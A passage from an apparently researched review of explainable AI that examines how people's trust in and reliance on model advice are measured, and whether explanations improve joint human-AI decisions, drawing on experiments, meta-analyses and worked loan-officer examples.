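Several of these difficulties appear together in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 418 adults, chosen to represent the UK population, assessed a skin-cancer model's output for 15 photographs of skin lesions. Each photograph came with a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the model was likely to be on that kind of image, and a saliency map. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much they trusted the prediction, and how trustworthy and how accurate they thought it was.

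The researchers varied two things at random. Each participant got one of five sets of cases, which differed in how often the model was right. They also got one of five introductions:

- no example predictions
- two examples where the model was confident
- two examples where it was not
- one example of each kind
- one of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can greatly change the model's output

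Participants' ratings of trust and trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.93, although researchers distinguish carefully between the two concepts. The two ratings also correlated with estimated accuracy, at 0.91 and 0.87 respectively. Participants may not distinguish the concepts, or they may have moved three neighbouring sliders to about the same place. Either way, the question about trust added little to the question about accuracy, whose answer researchers can check.

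The introductions had small effects. It made no difference whether the examples showed the model at its best or at its worst. People who saw how easily the model's output changed gave average trust ratings of about 73, compared with about 67 for those who saw no examples, perhaps because an honest warning about a weakness makes a system seem more trustworthy. On a 30-item questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole, the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for how trusting people were to begin with.

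To measure calibration, Ventura and colleagues calculated how far each person's ratings were from the model's actual performance. This requires choosing a measure of performance. Suppose 5 of the 15 lesions are melanomas, and the model catches 4 of them but also raises 4 false alarms. It is right on 10 of 15 cases, an accuracy of 67%. Its recall, the share of melanomas it catches, is 80%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 50%. A trust rating of 67 then matches the model's accuracy, but is too low for its recall and too high for its precision.

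On average across several such measures, the set of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust ratings were, and the introduction added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases mattered far more than what people heard beforehand, and that people seem to notice differences in prediction quality.

But some of that gap comes from the arithmetic. If everybody rated every case 70 without looking at it, people whose model was right on 11 of 15 cases (73%) would be off by 3 points, and those whose model was right on 8 (53%) would be off by 17. The set of cases would then explain all the differences in calibration, even though nobody had looked at the cases. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation, and the introduction explained another 5.4%. So the cases did influence people, but by this measure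 not much more than the introductions did.

Calibration showed no sign of improving over the 15 cases, but this evidence is limited because the statistical models for tracking calibration over time did not produce reliable results. The participants also never learned the correct diagnoses, so they could not tell which predictions had been wrong. The study suggests that seeing more explained predictions is not enough to calibrate people who get no feedback. Ahn and colleagues' participants, who did learn the outcomes, changed their behaviour.

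### One correlation from 90 studies

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies. They found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.22. This is weak by the scale in the paper's text, which classes anything from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak, although the abstract calls it moderate. Squaring 0.2 gives 0.04, so explainability would account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

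The studies' results also varied, and about 78% of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. This is unsurprising, since the studies covered many kinds of system and explanation and measured trust in different ways. The average of 0.2 may therefore describe few situations well.

Even a strong positive correlation between explanation and trust would not support the second premise, because it reflects only the level of trust, not how good the systems were. Suppose researchers test an explanation on two models, one right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and it raises trust in both from 0.6 to 0.8. The correlation is positive for both models, but trust has become better calibrated for the first and worse calibrated for the second. If the explanation had lowered trust in the second model to 0.5, as it ideally should, the correlation for that model would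 have been negative. To test the second premise, a study also has to vary or measure the quality of the model, as Hunsicker and colleagues did.

### The case for moving beyond explainable AI

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) conclude from results like these that the field should stop trying to win users' trust through explanations. They limit this argument to post-hoc explanations of complex models for end users, and do not object to readable models or to tools that help developers find faults.

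Afroogh and colleagues criticise a goal that DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, set for its explainable AI programme in 2016, that explanations should help users trust systems appropriately. They respond that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, and then follow the system's advice whether it is right or wrong. They also argue that most users cannot follow an accurate explanation of a complex model, while an explanation simple enough to follow leaves out or distorts what the model does.

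There is also a logical argument about surrogates, the simple models that stand in for complex ones. If a surrogate matched the original completely, people could understand the original and would not need the surrogate. If the match is incomplete, people need another explanation of how the two differ, then an explanation of that explanation, and so on without end.

Their alternative is verification, in which experts in a field would test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify the system for use. Users would rely on the certificate, much as patients rely on drug trials.

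The evidence that people follow wrong advice is a serious problem for the second premise. The argument about surrogates is less convincing, because an incomplete explanation can be enough for a particular purpose. A loan applicant who learns that one fewer missed payment would have led to approval does not need to know the rest of the model. The lender can check the claim by rerunning the model with that input changed, so checking it does not require an endless series of further explanations.

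Afroogh and colleagues also list both raised and lowered trust among the symptoms of failure, though they acknowledge that lower trust can be a success if it makes users aware of a system's limits. One cannot tell which of these results count against explanations without knowing how good each system was.

Explanations may do better when researchers judge them by performance. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people solving chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after empty ones. Eiband and colleagues' results suggest that trust questionnaires can miss this difference. Unlike chess puzzles, though, most decisions that people make with an AI's help have no known solution.

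Certification would not remove the problem of trust either, because users would have to judge how far to trust the certificate, and a seal of approval can impress people even if the testing behind it was poor. Certifiers also need ways to find faults that do not show up in ordinary test data, such as the pneumonia model's rule about asthma, and reading the model is one way. The critique is a good reason to give up trust as the goal of explanations for users, but a much weaker reason to give up explanations that help people with tasks whose results can be scored.

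### Real-world performance is hard to measure too

Task performance may be harder to measure than this comparison suggests. A test set has an answer for every case, but in practice the right answer is often unknown. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A court records arrests, which are not the same as crimes. Ventura and colleagues mention a review of skin-cancer classifiers that matched or beat non-specialist clinicians on selected test images, but whose performance varied widely across other datasets and settings.

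A developer who ignores these difficulties may be as wrong about accuracy as a user is about trust. But people can usually agree on what information is missing, and sometimes they can obtain it. The lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. A hospital can confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy. No comparable test would show that an officer's trust in one prediction should have been 0.6 rather than 0.8.

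Judging whether trust is well placed also requires measuring performance first. Suppose a lender checks its model only on the applicants it approved and finds 80% accuracy, but the true figure for all applicants is 70%. An officer whose trust is 0.8 will appear perfectly calibrated, even though that trust is too high. A test for warranted trust has the same weakness, because researchers have to know how much they changed the model's trustworthiness. Every error in measuring performance carries over to the judgement about trust, adding to the problems with questionnaires, irrelevant cues and low stakes.

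Asking people about their trust in a model is still worthwhile, even if raising that trust is a poor goal, because a performance score can leave out things they reasonably care about. When officers distrust a model that has done well in tests, the developer should find out what worries them before writing a more persuasive explanation.

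## Appropriate reliance and how it is measured

A lender cannot directly observe how much a loan officer trusts a model, but it can check its records to see whether the officer followed the model's advice. The third premise of the common argument is that an officer whose trust matches the model's abilities will also rely on it appropriately. An officer can over-rely on the model by accepting wrong advice or under-rely on it by rejecting correct advice. Researchers disagree about when a person should follow advice, so the same decisions can be appropriate under one definition and inappropriate under another.

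### From questionnaires to counts

Researchers studying explanations have used the word "trust" for both an attitude and a behaviour. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, compare two examples from 2019. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, defined trust as the share of cases in which people followed the model's prediction, and found that some explanations increased it. Cheng and colleagues showed people how an algorithm decided on university admissions, measured trust with a questionnaire, and found that the explanations made no difference. These results need not conflict, because only Lai and Tan measured behaviour, while the questionnaire measured attitude.

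Researchers may be wrong if they infer reliance from a trust questionnaire, or trust from a count of how often people follow a system. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of reliance without trust, in which a customer doubts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Someone who generally trusts an adviser can also reject one recommendation. According to *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025), trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

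For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students about getting help with their studies. The students' trust in a source of help did not match how much they used it. They trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of seeming incompetent. They thought AI systems made mistakes but used them heavily because the systems were available at any hour and nobody would judge them. One student called AI "terrible at math" but also the only option when stuck at 2 a.m. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, and the students were describing where they go for help, not whether they accept a particular answer. Still, a more accurate view of the AI would not remove their reasons for using it.

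A larger study of fact-checking, *Show me the evidence* (2026), found a correlation of 0.43 between trusting an AI system and following its advice, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in following advice. But the correlation was negative within each of the three groups, which saw different explanations (−0.35, −0.35 and −0.17, the last of which could be due to chance). The overall correlation must therefore be positive because the groups that trusted the system more on average also followed its advice more. This makes the overall correlation poor evidence that increasing a particular person's trust would lead them to follow more advice.

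### Why calibrated trust is not enough

Trust that is calibrated on average does not tell people which advice to follow, as the example of Ana, Ben and Cleo showed. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model is right 70% of the time, and an officer knows this and follows 70% of its advice. If the officer cannot tell good advice from bad, a formula from Schoeffer and colleagues gives their expected accuracy:

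0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

The first product is the share of cases in which people follow right advice, and the second is the share in which they reject wrong advice. They would get 70% of cases right by following all the advice. To do better, they need to know something about the individual cases.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) reports two experiments in which seeing the model's confidence in each prediction helped people calibrate their trust, but calibration alone did not improve their decisions. The paper suggests that people also need their own knowledge to make up for the model's errors. If the model has low confidence in its prediction for a self-employed applicant and the officer is just as likely to be wrong, rejecting the model's advice won't make the decision more accurate.

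### Eight combinations of decision and advice

To find out whether advice changed a decision, most researchers ask for one decision before the advice and another after it, as Tsuchiya and Baba did. The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, set out how three views in the literature label them:

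| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | – | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
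| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | – | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view ignores the decision a person makes before seeing the advice. If the advice and the final decision are both wrong, the case counts as over-reliance, even if the person had already chosen the wrong answer alone. Schemmer and colleagues object that a mistake caused by a model's advice is morally different from one the person would have made anyway.

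Their alternative, the appropriateness view, leaves out the four combinations in which the person's first decision and the advice agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out that nobody can tell in these cases whether the person relied on the advice or had the same opinion already.

In their dominance view, Cabitza and colleagues keep all eight combinations and assess whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision. Their labels can mislead readers who know the usual terms. For example, they call switching from a wrong answer to right advice "beneficial over-reliance", although over-reliance elsewhere means accepting wrong advice.

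Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, and found 22. Ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view, so over-reliance rates from different papers may not measure the same thing. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. The results may not apply to loan officers or doctors, who know their field and have more at stake.

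The two-step method also changes the task in which it measures reliance. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already committed to an answer may stick to it, and that deciding alone first may reduce over-reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to study people who see the task and the advice together, because many workplaces present them that way. But without a first decision, researchers cannot tell whether people changed their minds because of the advice or already agreed with it.

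### Two ratios and a hundred cases

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance with two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases with the person wrong at first and the model right in which the person switches to the model's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases with the person right at first and the model wrong in which the person keeps their own answer.

A score of 1 on both would mean the person always sides with whichever of the two is right. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a theoretical ideal, because some of a model's errors are random and nobody can spot them.

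In this invented example, an officer decides on 100 loans, first without explanations of the model's advice and then with them. To keep the sums simple, the officer never changes an answer that matches the model's.

| Who is right at first | Cases | Right in the end, without explanations | Right in the end, with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the model | 24 | 12 | 20 |
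| Only the officer | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Neither | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 79 |

Without explanations, the officer accepts the advice in 12 of the 24 cases where their initial answer was wrong and the advice was right, so relative AI reliance is 0.50. They keep their answer in 10 of the 14 cases where it was right and the advice was wrong, so relative self-reliance is 0.71. With explanations, they accept right advice in 20 of the 24 cases, which raises relative AI reliance to 0.83, but they keep their right answer in only 3 of the 14, which lowers relative self-reliance to 0.21.

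Accuracy rises by only one point, from 78 to 79, but the officer's behaviour changes a lot. The explanations led the officer to accept eight more correct recommendations and seven more incorrect ones. If wrongly approving a loan and wrongly refusing one have different costs, the lender could easily be worse off.

On the traditional view, the officer without explanations followed 68 of the 80 pieces of right advice, or 85%. That figure includes the 56 cases in which the officer already agreed with the advice, while the ratio of 0.50 covers only the cases in which the advice could make a difference.

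The model alone would get 80 right (56 + 24), and an officer who always sided with whichever was right would get 94 (56 + 24 + 14). According to Schemmer and colleagues, to beat the model the officer must gain more correct decisions by rejecting wrong advice than they lose by rejecting right advice. This condition also assumes that the officer doesn't change answers they share with the model. Without explanations the officer gains 10 and loses 12, and with explanations they gain 3 and lose 4. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if it leads to complementary performance, so by their definition the officer's reliance is not appropriate with or without explanations.

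People can reach the same accuracy while relying on a model in different ways. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine a model that is right 70% of the time and people who follow half of its advice at random, which makes them right half the time. One explanation leads people to follow 30% of the advice, and another leads them to follow 90%. Both raise accuracy to 60%. The people who follow 30% catch every error the model makes but also reject more than half of its right advice, while those who follow 90% catch none of the errors.

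### What happens to the ratios in experiments

Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the model was right about half of them. Half the participants saw only the model's advice, and the others also saw the words that had influenced it most, highlighted with LIME. The highlights raised relative AI reliance, which measures how often people accept right advice, from 30% to 39%, a result on the border of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance, which measures how often they reject wrong advice, hardly changed, at 72% and 69%.

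The highlights had no effect on trust. However, people who trusted the model more accepted more of its advice, both correct and incorrect, so they had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. This weakens the case for raising trust to improve decisions, but it matters less for the third premise, which concerns trust that fits the model. Participants rated their trust after the task, so some may have reported high trust because they had just followed a lot of advice.

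*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a trade-off like the one in the loan example. Explanations that included example cases raised relative AI reliance compared with feature contributions alone. But they lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation by between 1 and 25%, so the harm could be trivial or serious.

A combined measure of appropriate reliance can rise without evidence that people have become better at correcting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised such a measure by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people corrected wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

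People adjust their reliance on a model when they learn the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed hard two-answer questions with a language model that had been told which answer to argue for. Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation followed the model 67% of the time if it had always been right, and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the model that was always right was no more persuasive than the one that was always wrong. Students in a trial run got only 47% of the questions right, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the arguments against.

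### Grading the outcome or the strategy

All these measures depend on whether the advice turned out to be right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call reliance defined this way "outcome-graded" and argue that it can count sensible decisions as mistakes. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time at some task and a model 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure about a case and follows the model, which happens to be wrong. An outcome-graded measure counts this as over-reliance, although following the model was the better choice.

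Chance can also make the grade inconsistent. For example, a model predicts that two loan applicants with identical records will both repay. An officer approves both loans, and one applicant repays while the other defaults. By the outcome-graded definition, the officer relied on the model appropriately in the first case and inappropriately in the second, though the officer could not have told the cases apart.

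Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, in which following advice is appropriate if the person can expect the model to do better than they would. Someone who knows only the model's track record can do no better than always follow the model if it is more accurate than they are on average, and otherwise always follow their own judgement. Someone who also knows details of the case can be more selective, as when a photographer overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow because it often goes wrong there. People can also take into account what the model advises. If a lending model rarely approves a bad loan but often refuses good ones, an officer can accept its approvals and examine only its refusals.

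People can score well on reliance and still make poor decisions. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let both of them recognise exactly when it is right, so they accept those answers and work out the rest themselves. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. With the AI, Avery reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Both have almost perfect outcome-graded reliance, but Blake still gets 45% of the images wrong.

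Judging reliance by the person's strategy, rather than by whether the answer was right, is fairer to the person but harder to do. A researcher can easily mark an answer right or wrong, but to judge the strategy they have to estimate how likely the person and the model each were to be right on a given case. People may also misjudge their own accuracy or the model's, and then a sensible strategy will lead to bad decisions.

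### How much people rely, and on which advice

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to make that estimate. It starts from a contradiction that also appears in the loan example. With explanations, the officer gets 79 cases right, one fewer than if they had always followed the model, so it seems they should follow it more. But 11 of the 15 mistakes they make when they and the model disagree come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should follow it less.

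Guo and colleagues separate how often a person follows the model from how well they choose the cases in which to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability of following the model when it disagrees with the person's own answer. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always picks the answer more likely to be right. A person over-relies if they follow the model more often than this ideal decision-maker would, and under-relies if they follow it less often. Over-reliance here means a general tendency, so a single unlucky decision does not count.

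The officer and the model disagree in 38 of the 100 cases. If the available information were enough to tell who is right every time, the ideal decision-maker would follow the model in 24 of them, or 63%, and get 94 cases right overall. The officer's shortfall then has two parts:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Times the officer follows the model in the 38 disagreements | 16 (42%) | 31 (82%) |
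| Best possible score at that reliance level | 56 + 16 + 14 = 86 | 56 + 24 + 7 = 87 |
| Reliance loss: points lost by following too rarely or too often | 94 − 86 = 8 | 94 − 87 = 7 |
| Discrimination loss: points lost by following in the wrong cases | 86 − 78 = 8 | 87 − 79 = 8 |

To compare different experiments, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that working together could add, which here is 94 − 80 = 14 points. By this measure, the explanations moved the officer from under-reliance to over-reliance and did not reduce the loss from choosing the wrong cases.

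The explanations look worse when the officers are compared with chance. An officer who followed the model in 16 of the 38 disagreements at random would get about 74 cases right on average, so the 78 scored by the officer without explanations shows some skill at choosing. Following the model in 31 at random would give about 78, and the officer with explanations gets only 79, so nearly all of that officer's score comes from following the model more often.

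The losses also depend on how well an ideal decision-maker could do. If nothing in the applications showed when the model was wrong, the best strategy would be to follow it every time and score 80, so it would be unfair to judge the officer against a score of 94. In real experiments, researchers have to estimate this upper limit from the data.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations had not improved the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The new analysis confirmed that people followed the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and this conclusion held under a more cautious estimate of the upper limit.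 Adjusting people's overall trust to the AI's accuracy could therefore have recovered only a small part of the loss. Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations to show where a model tends to be right or wrong.

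## Whether explanations make joint decisions better

A loan officer who accepts a model's good advice and rejects its bad advice should make better decisions. This fourth premise of the common argument is nearly self-evident, but it depends on two conditions. First, the officer has to be right in some cases where the model is wrong, since they cannot correct each other if they make the same mistakes. Second, someone who rejects wrong advice has to find the right answer instead. When the only choices are to approve or refuse a loan, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, but someone who rejects a wrong answer to an exam question with four options can still pick another wrong answer.

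Researchers can directly test whether explanations improve joint decisions by giving one group a model's advice and another group the same advice with explanations, then comparing how many decisions each group gets right.

### Doing better than both the person and the model

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, argued that explanations should lead to complementary performance, where person and model together do better than either would alone. They had noticed a pattern in eight earlier experiments. In all eight, people did better with explained advice than without any help, but the model alone would have done better still. Three of the eight had these results:

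| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with explained advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Predicting someone's income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the fat content of meals | 46% | 75% | 74% |

Results like these are weak evidence that people understood the explanations. Suppose a model is right 87% of the time on a task with two answers. If an explanation persuades people to follow a random 90% of the model's advice instead of a random 80%, their accuracy rises from 72% to 80%, although they still can't tell when the model is wrong. If the person and the model are equally accurate, switching to the model's answers at random gains nothing on average, so any improvement has to come from judging when to switch.

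Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) note in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* that when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, any improvement over a person deciding alone is worthwhile, even if the person and model together do no better than the model alone. A lender in that position should still check whether a cheaper method, such as telling loan officers the model's track record, would work as well as the explanations.

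### A model about as accurate as the people

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiment so that explanations could not improve accuracy just by persuading people to follow the model. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. In pilot studies, unaided people got 87%, 85% and 67% right. The researchers then selected cases on which the model was right 84% of the time for both kinds of review and 65% for the law school questions.

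Each group had about 100 people, who judged 50 reviews or answered 20 questions and learned the right answer after each one. In the review tasks, they earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by copying the model. One group worked without the model, another saw its recommendation and confidence, and the rest also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanations were words that LIME highlighted or phrases that a researcher picked. For the law school questions, a researcher wrote short arguments, because no program at the time could produce reasonable ones.

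People who saw only the model's recommendation and confidence got 89% of the beer reviews right, compared with 84% for the model and 82% for people working alone. They also outperformed both the model and people working alone on the other two tasks. Adding explanations did not significantly improve on these results. For example, people who also saw highlights supporting the model's answer got 88% of the beer reviews right.

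The averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right. When it was wrong, explanations made people less accurate on beer reviews and law school questions, but helped by about 5% on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the model's errors on book reviews and learned to be wary of it.

They also tried an adaptive explanation, which presented the case for both answers when the model's confidence was low. Participants then followed uncertain advice less often, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to notice the model's confident errors and work out the answer themselves when they doubted its advice. More convincing explanations did not help either. For beer reviews, 53% of participants found the researcher's phrases useful, compared with 38% for the automatic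 highlights, but accuracy did not differ significantly. When describing how they worked, 42% of participants with explanations mentioned using them, but only 5% said they used them to check the model's reasoning.

The comparison was demanding because confidence scores are themselves useful. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), four groups received advice from models that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The groups were right 53 to 57% of the time before the advice and 67 to 78% afterwards. People did better when the model's confidence was a better guide to whether its answer was right.

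### The results of 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. If people's accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points around the average, a *g* of 0.2 is a gap of about 2 percentage points.

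| Comparison | Pooled effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Together, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for tasks of deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for tasks of creating | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

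AI helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. The combination showed a loss in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do when they use AI advice on a loan or a diagnosis. It showed a gain in creation tasks, where people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. That gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

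The last two rows suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to take advice on it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%.

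In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to joint decisions. They suggest that researchers give explanations less attention. The evidence for that advice is weaker than one would expect from the number of experiments, because the analysis mostly compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have differed in task, model or participants. The results also varied enormously, so an average near zero can include explanations that help as well as some that harm.

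This evidence consists of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Each effect size measures a single comparison, and many experiments contributed several. Later papers disagree about the size of the evidence. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, describe it as 370 studies.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers to see whether participants were told the right answers during the task. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. When participants got explanations without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When they got both, people and AI together tended to do better (*g* = 0.30, though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48). They conclude that explanations help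 mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is.

This plausibly explains many failures, but it rests on 24 effect sizes, and none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback. Bansal and colleagues gave all participants feedback, and the explanations still added no benefit. Feedback is also scarce in much real work. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

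### Heat maps in a factory and in radiology

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from experiments with people doing their own jobs. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. A model gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. Half the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the areas that looked abnormal. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists, with or without a heat map, looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion.

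Most boards and lungs were healthy, so Senoner and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of problem cases and the share of healthy cases that people classify correctly. Someone who approved every board would score 50%.

| | Score only | Score and heat map | Model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factory: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Factory: defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
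| Factory: wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Radiology: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Radiology: lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Radiology: wrong advice overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |

The heat maps improved balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points in the factory and 4.7 in radiology, without slowing people down. Factory workers followed more of the model's correct advice and overruled more of its wrong advice, as the common argument would lead us to expect. Radiologists also followed more of the correct advice, which reduced their false alarms, but they found no more lesions and overruled slightly less of the wrong advice.

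Both groups with heat maps scored a little above the model. This doesn't show complementary performance, because nobody worked without the model and we therefore don't know how well people would have done alone. The figures on wrong advice also come from very few images. Judging by its published scores, the model was wrong about five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays.

Heat maps also improved laypeople's balanced accuracy on the factory task, by 6.3 points, so expertise does not explain why these explanations succeeded where those of Bansal and colleagues failed. A more likely reason is that a heat map shows a worker where to check whether a component is missing, while a highlighted word in a review doesn't settle whether the reviewer liked the beer. The factory workers also had more room to improve. Those who saw only the score did 7 points worse than the model, so they could improve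 a good deal just by following it, whereas Bansal and colleagues' comparison group had already beaten the model.

Experts do not always benefit from explanations. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 laypeople to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4's advice was right 80% of the time. With the advice alone, tutors scored 70% and laypeople 74%. When highlights, written reasons or both were added, tutors scored between 71% and 73% and laypeople between 75% and 77%. Neither kind of explanation had a significant effect on accuracy, and neither group's average reached the model's. Written reasons made people accept more wrong advice. Explanations also raised the average time per case from 6 or 7 seconds to between 10 and 13.

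Reviews of medical studies also find mixed results. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) is more favourable, reporting positive effects on diagnosis in 23 of 34 studies. But some of those gains may come from the AI's advice rather than its explanations. In one of the studies, neurosurgical diagnosis improved from 82.5% to 88.5% when doctors received both a diagnosis and a saliency map from an AI. Comparing them with unaided doctors cannot separate the effect of the map from that of the diagnosis. Advice alone usually helps. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reports that clinicians did better with AI than without it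 in 76 of 87 studies.

### How much an explanation could add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman approach the mixed results from the other end, by working out how much any explanation could improve a decision. They begin with an ideal reasoner who knows how often every combination of inputs, prediction and outcome occurs, and always picks the option with the best expected result. Suppose this reasoner sees a loan application and the model's prediction. A program that computes an explanation from those two things always produces the same explanation for the same application and prediction, so seeing it rules nothing out:

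P(repays | application, prediction, explanation) = P(repays | application, prediction)

In the toy lending model, an ideal reasoner who sees an income of 40,000 and two missed payments can already work out that income contributes +8 and the missed payments −6, so the explanation is redundant. If the reasoner has all the model's inputs, the prediction is redundant too, because they can also work it out.

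Real people do gain from explanations at times, so the gain has to come from their limits. They don't know the model's formula, they overlook a shadow on an X-ray, or they cannot weigh twenty facts at once. An explanation can direct them to information they already had and failed to use. Guo and colleagues therefore define three values, shown here with invented figures for 100 loan applicants, of whom 60 would repay:

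| Value of explanation | What it compares | Loan example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theoretic | An ideal reasoner with the application, against one who knows only the overall repayment rate | 80 − 60 = 20 |
| Human-complementary | An ideal reasoner with the application, against one who sees only what officers decide without the explanation | 80 − 70 = 10 |
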